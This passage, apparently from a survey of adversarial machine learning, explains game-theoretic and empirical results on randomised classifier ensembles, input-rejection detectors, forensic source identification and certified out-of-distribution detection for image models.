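| Ordinary network | 88% / 0% | 62% / 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 83% / 42% | 58% / 26% |
| Mix of h₁ and h₂ | 80% / 55% | 56% / 40% |

Many defenders would accept a loss of 2 or 3 percentage points in accuracy on unaltered images for a gain of 13 or 14 points in robust accuracy. The attack also seemed well informed enough. The usual test of a randomised defence, called expectation over transformation, follows the gradient of the average error over all possible draws. Testers often have to estimate this average from random samples, but Pinot and colleagues could compute it exactly because they had only two networks with known probabilities.

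### Why averaging misleads the attacker

Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the problem lies in the averaging. Suppose an image consists of two numbers and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. Classifier A makes a mistake if the first number rises by at least 0.9, and classifier B does if the second number rises by that much. An attacker who raises only the first number, by 1, fools A and so succeeds half the time when the defender picks A or B with equal probability. An attack that follows the gradient of the average error instead raises both numbers equally, by about 0.71 each. This fools neither classifier, so the tester records an accuracy of 100%, although the accuracy against the best attack is 50%.

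More steps wouldn't help, because the average error is highest at that point. Robey and colleagues described a similar mismatch in adversarial training, where the alteration with the highest smooth error may leave the label unchanged. Here, the averaged attack acts as if it were attacking a third classifier that the defender never uses, whose weights blend those of A and B. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove for linear classifiers that the attack can fail to find a successful alteration even when one exists and every classifier labels the original correctly.

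Training can make this worse by making the networks' gradients differ more. If two equally likely networks have opposite gradients of the same size, the average is zero, so the attack never moves from its starting point. Several ensemble methods are designed to make the networks' gradients differ, so they can score well in this test without being any harder to fool.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, targets the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. In the linear case, it finds the direction that fools the current network most quickly and adds enough of it to the existing alteration to fool that network, if the budget allows. It then rescales the result to the budget, and keeps it only if the expected accuracy of the mix does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers that are all initially right, ARC finds a successful alteration whenever one exists,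 though not necessarily the most damaging one.

They then tested mixes built with Pinot and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, using five network designs. The mixes looked considerably more robust than h₁, the single adversarially trained network, under the averaged attack, but their robust accuracy fell below that of h₁ alone under ARC.

The figures published by Pinot and colleagues already hint at the problem. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can fool the adversarially trained network on 58% of images. If the attacker alters those images to fool h₁ and ignores h₂ completely, the mix gets them right at most 20% of the time. Its robust accuracy can therefore be no higher than

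0.42 + 0.58 · 0.20 = 53.6%

The reported figure is 55%. The difference is larger in a test that limits the Euclidean distance to 0.8. The adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 35% in that test, so the limit for the mix is 48%, but the paper reports 53%. The limit assumes that h₁ was as robust in the mix as the network tested separately. If so, the averaged attack reduced accuracy less than an attack on only one of the two classifiers would have.

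A similar calculation shows how the mix can be worse than h₁ alone. Hamm and Mehra found that ordinary training on a fixed set of altered images gives little protection against new attacks, so suppose the attacker can fool h₂ on every image. On the 42% of images where h₁ withstands attack, the mix is right 80% of the time, which contributes 33.6 points. On the other 58%, it is right 20% of the time if no single alteration fools both networks, and never right otherwise. The mix therefore beats the 42% of h₁ alone only if, for more than 72% of those vulnerable images, no single alteration fools both networks. In Pinot and colleagues' theory, h₂ is an exact best response and the attacker never has such an alteration, but this is not guaranteed for a trained network.

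These results do not refute the theorems, which assume that the attacker finds the best response to the mix. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that randomised ensembles need better training methods. Meunier and colleagues had already tried a more demanding method, in which every network keeps training on images altered to fool the current mix. With up to four networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was a little over 1 percentage point higher than with adversarial training of a single network, and accuracy on unaltered images was no lower. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They selected the better of two runs and describe the evidence as too limited for precise conclusions. Their final test also used attacks adapted to the mix by averaging, so the real gain could be even smaller.

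For a mix of two networks, a tester can guard against this error by also attacking each network separately and then both together, and counting the most damaging result for each image. K networks form 2ᴷ − 1 groups to attack, which means 15 for four networks and more than 1,000 for ten. Each added network roughly doubles the number of groups, so the tester soon cannot check them all, and a large mix may look safe only because nobody has found the alteration that fools most of its networks.

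### When the person altering the image needs protection

All these games treat the person who alters the image as a threat. In *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017), that person is instead protecting privacy. They want to share photographs online without letting a program identify the people in them, so they make small changes that cause the program to give the wrong name. The program's operator can first try to remove the changes, for instance by blurring or cropping the photograph, and the person sharing it doesn't know which of these countermeasures the operator will use.

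Here the person altering the image benefits from randomness. An alteration designed to survive blurring may not survive cropping, so if the choice were predictable, the operator would know which countermeasure to use. Oh and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game and compute a mix of alterations that limits how often the program recognises people, whichever of the modelled countermeasures the operator chooses.

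The limit holds only for the countermeasures included in the game. Once a photograph is online, its alteration is fixed, but the operator can keep a copy and process it in several ways. If the operator can combine the answers, doing so is another countermeasure, and the person sharing the photograph has to include it in the game before choosing the mix.

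## Refusing inputs that look invalid

A randomised classifier must label every image, but a defender who can reject inputs can refuse any that don't look valid. This seems to require no knowledge of how attackers work. The drawback is that the defender also wrongly refuses some valid inputs, and the share it refuses is called the false alarm rate.

### The single-class game

El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, treat this as a zero-sum game. They have in mind systems that learn to recognise a legitimate user and must keep everyone else out. The defender knows how often valid users produce each input x, written P(x), but has no examples of attacks. For each input, the defender chooses a probability r(x) of refusing it, subject to a false alarm limit δ:

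Σ P(x) · r(x) ≤ δ

The attacker, who may know both P and r, then chooses a distribution Q and draws inputs from it. The defender's payoff is the share of attacks refused, Σ Q(x) · r(x). A fixed rule sets every r(x) to 0 or 1, while a randomised rule can use any value in between.

Suppose the attacker can send any input and the false alarm limit is 5%, meaning that the average probability of refusal among valid inputs is at most 5%. At least one valid input must then have a refusal probability of 5% or less. The attacker can find the input with the lowest refusal probability and send it every time, so no rule is guaranteed to stop more than 5% of attacks.

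A fixed rule does worse than a randomised one. It must accept at least one input that valid users produce, since otherwise the false alarm rate would be 100%, and the attacker can copy that input and always get in. A randomised defender can reach the 5% maximum by giving every input that valid users can produce the same 5% chance of being refused. The defender can also refuse every input that valid users never produce without causing any false alarms.

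How much this result matters depends on what makes an input valid. If validity depends on appearance, a copied valid input isn't a counterfeit, and a defender who knew P exactly could refuse every noise pattern that a digit network classifies as "0". But nobody knows P exactly for images, so the defender has to guess which unseen images are valid. If validity depends on origin, even perfect knowledge of P doesn't help. An intruder who can give a phone's face recogniser the same image as the owner would will get in at least 95% of the time if the recogniser uses only the image.

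### Limits on what the attacker can send

El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that restricting the attacker's knowledge of P, r or δ doesn't improve the defender's best guarantee. Protection has to come from limits on what the attacker can send. They therefore require the attacker's distribution to differ from the valid one by at least Λ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x) / P(x)) ≥ Λ

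If an attacker always sends the same input, and valid users send that input with frequency p, the divergence is log₂(1/p). This is 1 bit for an input that makes up half of valid traffic and about 10 bits for one that makes up a thousandth. The limit therefore prevents the attacker from relying entirely on the most common inputs. This makes it a suitable model of an intruder who can't watch legitimate users to see what they usually do. The reverse divergence, D(P‖Q), would not work, because the attacker could make it as large as required by almost never sending some valid input, without otherwise changing its strategy.

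In a small example, valid users send one common input 90% of the time and each of two rare inputs 5% of the time. The false alarm limit is 5% and Λ is 1.24 bits, so the attacker must send rare inputs at least half the time.

| Defender's rule | Attacker's best response | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse one of the rare inputs | Send the other rare input and the common one | 0% |
| Refuse every input 5% of the time | Anything allowed | 5% |
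| Refuse each rare input half the time, never the common one | Send a rare input half the time | 25% |

For this limit and a family of similar ones, El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the attacker needs at most two inputs, one rarer and one more common, unless the defender can do no better than refuse every input with the same probability. A linear programme finds the best refusal probabilities, and there is always a best rule that refuses rare inputs at least as often as common ones.

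The limit does not always help. In one example, sixteen inputs each make up 5% of valid traffic, a seventeenth makes up 20%, and Λ is 3 bits. The best rule then does no better than refusing every input with the same probability. The sixteen rarer inputs together account for 80% of valid traffic, so concentrating refusals on them causes too many false alarms. In simulations with 50 possible inputs and a 5% false alarm limit, neither fixed nor randomised rules were effective at small values of Λ. As Λ rose, the randomised rules let through significantly fewer attacks than the fixed ones, until Λ was large enough for both to perform similarly.

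Most practical methods estimate which inputs are rare and use a fixed rule to refuse those. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that this is the best fixed rule if the attacker has a wide enough choice of distributions, including ones that favour rare inputs. But an intruder who has spied on legitimate users can defeat it by always sending their most common input, which the rule accepts. A defender who expected this attack could refuse that input every time, if its frequency among valid inputs was below the false alarm limit.

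### Telling two sources apart

It is hard to say what would force a real attacker to respect a minimum divergence, though the assumption is convenient. Mauro Barni, Benedetta Tondi and their colleagues instead limit how much the attacker may alter a signal, which is closer to the perturbation budget used for images. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) includes the motivating example of a forensic analyst who must decide whether a certain camera took a picture while someone tries to disguise the picture's origin.

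In this model, a file is a long sequence of n values, each drawn independently from the file's source. The defender looks only at the file's histogram, which records how often each value occurs. The attacker alters a file from the wrong source, with a limit on the average change per value. The probability of a false alarm must shrink exponentially as files get longer, at least as fast as 2^(−λn).

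If both players know the valid source, the defender's best rule is to accept a file when the divergence of its histogram from that source is below λ minus a small correction, which shrinks to zero as files get longer. For long files, this rule is best whatever the attacker does. As in the single-class game, the defender needs to know only the valid source, not the wrong one. The attacker's best response is to bring the file's histogram as close to the valid source as the distortion limit allows.

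In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) ask how much alteration the defender can tolerate. They define the security margin as the largest average change at which the defender can still make both kinds of error shrink exponentially, and they prove that it equals the earth mover distance between the two sources. If the two histograms are piles of soil, this distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance it travels.

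Suppose a camera produces grey levels 100 and 102 equally often, and a scanner produces only level 100. To imitate the camera, the attacker has to raise half the scanner's pixels by two levels, an average change of one level per pixel. If the limit on the average change is 0.8, the attacker can raise only 40% of the pixels, and with enough pixels the defender can distinguish a 60:40 split from an even one. If the limit is 1, the attacker can reproduce the camera's histogram, so a larger picture doesn't help the defender.

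If both players have only samples from the valid source, instead of exact knowledge of it, the attacker does better at a given λ, but the security margin is unchanged. But *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) finds that the margin shrinks below the earth mover distance if the attacker can tamper with the samples. It reaches zero at a critical share of corrupted samples, beyond which the attacker doesn't need to alter the file.

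Some attackers also alter valid files, for example to remove one camera's fingerprint from a picture and implant another's. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, allow average changes of up to Δ₀ to files from the valid source and Δ₁ to files from the other. If the measure of change is a true distance, the defender cannot reliably tell the sources apart when

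earth mover distance ≤ Δ₀ + Δ₁

In the example, the attacker can give both files the same 75:25 split by lowering a quarter of the camera's pixels by two levels and raising a quarter of the scanner's by two levels. This changes the pixels in each file by an average of half a level.

Tondi and colleagues also describe an attack that requires no knowledge of either source or of the defender's rule. The attacker chooses at random among the permitted kinds of alteration, where a kind specifies how many values of each level change to each other level. The number of kinds grows much more slowly than exponentially with file length, so the attacker picks the most damaging kind often enough that, for long files, the attack slows the decline in the defender's errors as much as one made with full information could.

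These theorems assume idealised sources. In real pictures, neighbouring pixels depend on each other, so a defender who compared neighbours might notice an alteration that leaves the histogram looking right. Tondi and colleagues expect their results to extend to statistics on neighbouring pixels, but the attacker would then also have to imitate the relations between pixels, and the margin would be a different distance.

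### Detectors of altered images

Detectors for image networks usually look for signs of alteration and don't model how often each valid image occurs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors, published in seven papers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried one attacker who was unaware of the detector, one who knew how the defender had trained it but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. Even against the unaware attacker, six detectors were significantly less effective than their designers believed. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five made the network no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images.

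Two of the simplest detectors learn from examples of altered images. One adds an extra class for them to the classifier, and the other is a separate network that answers "altered" or "natural". On MNIST, both caught at least 98% of the images made by an unaware attacker. To attack the separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single network with one additional output:

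extra score = (detector's score + 1) · highest class score

The detector's score is positive when it flags the image. The extra output then exceeds every class score, as long as the highest class score is positive, so an attack that makes the target class win must also fool the detector. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average Euclidean distance from the original of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector. The extra-class detector also failed on every image, at an average distance of 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the detectors increased the distance by less than 5%.

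Nine years later, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a detector against informed attackers from the start. They left the original classifier unchanged and trained a copy, the verifier, to recover the true labels of images altered to fool both networks. The system refuses an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class. They set the thresholds to refuse about 5% of unaltered images, then attacked the whole system on CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN, and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes.

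| Images | Unaltered images refused | Attacks accepted, up to 8 levels per pixel | Attacks accepted, Euclidean distance up to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57–58% | 96% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 56–57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51% | 38% |

The last two columns count only attacks that had already fooled the classifier. Refusing 5% of images at random would stop 5% of these attacks. The verifier stops 42% to 49% when the attack changes each pixel by up to 8 levels, the kind of change used in its training. Against the Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it does about as well as random refusal. The distance limit for that attack is generous, because changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels produces a distance of only 1.74. Still, an attacker with full information would know that the verifier had been trained against only one kind of change.

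Even the better results are modest. On CIFAR-10, the verifier refuses about 43% of successful attacks at 8 levels, and the user gets no label for the refused images. By contrast, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison labels about three quarters of attacked images correctly. The two tests used different attacks, but the gap is large.

### The attacker against the investigator

Combining detectors with different weaknesses makes it harder for the attacker to choose an alteration that evades them all. In *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues study a two-step test on ImageNet. The first step adds random noise to the image, removes it again, and flags the image if the classifier's label changes. This catches weak alterations, which move the image only just across the boundary between two classes. The second step looks for statistical traces of tampering,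 which are easier to find after a strong alteration. The attacker chooses the strength of the alteration, and the defender chooses how to divide a fixed allowance of false alarms between the two steps.

With an allowance of 3% and Carlini and Wagner's attack, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the investigator gives the whole allowance to the second step 67% of the time and to the first step 33% of the time. The attacker can require the target class to win by a score margin from 0 to 20, and chooses 10 in 87% of attacks and 5 in the rest. The test then detects 36% of the altered images. Against an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values, it detects 85%. The pixel-moving attack was harder for the first step to detect and Carlini and Wagner's was harder for the second, so results from one step alone would not have shown which attack was harder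 to detect.

Zeng and colleagues also consider an investigator who doesn't know which of four attacks is in use and thinks them equally likely. The detection rate for the Carlini and Wagner attack then falls from 36% to 20%. A larger false alarm allowance doesn't always help this investigator. The detection rate for the pixel-moving attack was lower with an allowance of 5% than with 4%, because at 5% the best division for the average attack was further from the best division for this one.

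The attacker in this game knows the payoffs but can choose only the strength of an existing attack. An attacker who knew the parameters could search for an alteration that passes both steps, as Carlini and Wagner did with their combined network. This extra option can lower but not raise the equilibrium detection rate, so an investigator with the same choices as before could detect at most 36% against that attacker.

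### Detection and classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detection has a limited advantage over classification, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong. He calls a detector robust on an image up to a distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every altered version within ε. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to ε/2 on at least the same share of images.

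The classifier first passes the image to the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the submitted one for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust up to ε on a handwritten 7, and the attacker alters the image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, it must label it "7". If it refuses, the search will find an image the detector accepts, because the original 7 is accepted and lies within ε/2. Any accepted image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the original, which means the detector must label it "7" too. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

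Conversely, a defender with a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can detect attacks of up to ε by refusing any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moved a 7 by up to ε and still got the label "1" accepted. Every image within ε/2 of the altered one would then also have to be labelled "1", including the image halfway back to the original. But that image is within ε/2 of the original, so a robust classifier would label it "7", and the detector would have refused the altered image. This detector has a high false alarm rate, because it also refuses valid images that lie too close to a boundary.

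Both constructions require searching every image within some distance, which is impractical for a deep network. Tramèr uses the first mainly to check whether published claims are plausible. That construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing time. A claim to have built a detector that implies a much better classifier than any yet built therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have built that classifier.

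Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available. For example, Miller and colleagues reported 75% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 detector at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best available classifier had 30%. Most of these claims came from tests with attacks that ignored the detector. The verifier passes the check easily. On CIFAR-10, it stops 43% of attacks at 8 levels, which implies a robust accuracy of no more than about 43% at 4 levels if nearly every attack fools the undefended classifier. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%.

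Results for defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theory. One certified classifier achieved a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4 levels, and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8 levels. At twice those distances, the classifier achieved 33% and the detector 32%.

Tramèr concludes that the option to refuse helps robustness little, if at all. But withstanding changes twice as large can be a big improvement. In his comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4 levels but only 59% at 10. The slow construction would turn the classifier that scored 79% into a detector with the same robust accuracy at 8 levels, although its accuracy on unaltered images would also be only 79%. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector that achieves this.

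The theorem also doesn't apply to every kind of attack. Its proof adds two distances together, which doesn't work for some measures of change, such as the size of a patch stuck on the picture. The theorem covers only altered versions of valid images, so a defender might be able to refuse other inputs, such as noise patterns far from every digit, without having solved robust classification.

### Guaranteed low confidence far from the training data

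Networks are often very confident about noise patterns, so rejecting only low-confidence images lets many of these patterns through. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) cites a proof that this overconfidence follows from the structure of ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As an input moves in a straight line away from the training data, it eventually stays in a region where the network is linear. There, the gaps between class scores usually keep growing with distance, and the softmax then gives one class a probability close to one.

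Nguyen and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that a model of how likely the image itself is could correct this. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) builds such a model into the classifier. Alongside the classifier, the defender trains one estimate of how common an image is among the task's own images and another of how common it is among outliers, which may be unrelated photographs or uniform noise. If w(x) is the resulting probability that image x belongs to the task, and there are K classes, the share for class k is

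w(x) · (classifier's share for k) + (1 − w(x)) · 1/K

With ten classes and w(x) = 1%, a classifier that would otherwise give one class 100% confidence gives it only 10.9%. The estimates are designed to make w(x) approach zero far from the training data, so the confidence in every class approaches 1/K there.

An attacker could respond by slightly altering an unrelated photograph, such as one of a chimpanzee submitted to a network with no class for chimpanzees, to raise the network's confidence. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) calculate an upper bound on the network's confidence across all permitted alterations of such a photograph. If the bound is below the defender's threshold for refusal, no permitted alteration can get that photograph accepted, however much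 the attacker knows. The 2020 paper reports that these guarantees also hold on collections of outliers not used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original task, even for CIFAR-10.

The guarantee applies to one starting image at a time. An attacker who can submit anything will look for a starting image with an unusually high bound, and a low average bound doesn't rule one out. The guarantee also doesn't cover the altered 7, which is close to valid digits, where the network has to be confident to be useful.

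### Where to refuse

The defender still has to decide which inputs close to valid images to refuse, and that choice depends on what the attacker already knows. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) illustrates this with a fraud filter that gives each payment a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts those below a threshold b. The filter may withhold its decision on 30% of payments and send them for review, choosing them either at random or because their scores are closest to b.

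A "gaming" attacker knows the classifier and wants an accepted input within a certain distance of the boundary. Refusing such inputs at random barely delays this attacker, since each attempt succeeds with a probability of 70%. Refusing all of them stops the attacker completely. An attacker who can change the input more will cross the refused band, so the band, like the stricter threshold in the four-pixel example, increases the change a counterfeit needs. The band has no effect on a noise pattern deep inside a class's region.

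A "learning" attacker doesn't know the classifier and sends queries to find its boundary. Refusals near the boundary help this attacker, because each one shows that the boundary is close. If the refusal band is narrow enough, the attacker can locate b to within a thousandth in about ten queries, since each answer either halves the remaining range or ends the search. If refusals are random and the queries are drawn at random from ordinary payments, the attacker needs on the order of a thousand queries.

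This comparison exaggerates the difference for a single threshold, because an attacker who chooses each query can also halve the range using only acceptances and rejections. Gaikwad proves that, for more complicated classifiers, random refusals can multiply the number of queries needed by up to about 1/ε in the worst case for the attacker, where ε is the error rate the attacker will tolerate in their copy. In favourable cases, such as linear classifiers with normally distributed data, the two rules require roughly the same number of queries. A wide band can also hide the exact boundary, but an attacker who only wants an input accepted can search for the edge of the accepted region instead.

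A defender who faces both attackers can mix the rules, using the random one for a share λ of queries and the boundary rule for the rest. The gaming attacker then needs 1/(0.7λ) attempts on average, or about 14 when λ is 0.1. Lowering λ delays this attacker but can make the classifier easier to learn. Gaikwad proves that no mix is better than another against both attackers. If the network's parameters are public, the other attacker has nothing left to learn, and the defender can concentrate on the gaming attacker.

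The experiments test only part of this theory. On seven tasks, attackers queried a linear classifier until their copy disagreed with it on only 2% of inputs. When each answer came with the nearest input of the opposite class, they needed about 5 times fewer queries for handwritten 1s and 7s, 10 times fewer for pictures of clothing and up to 200 times fewer for text. But that input reveals much more about the classifier than a refusal would.

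A simulation of the gaming attacker used census records and written questions, not images. The attacker succeeded in every trial against random refusals and in none against refusals near the boundary. However, the refused band covered 90% of the test inputs, while the random rule refused only 30%, so the result doesn't show which rule protects better at the same refusal rate.
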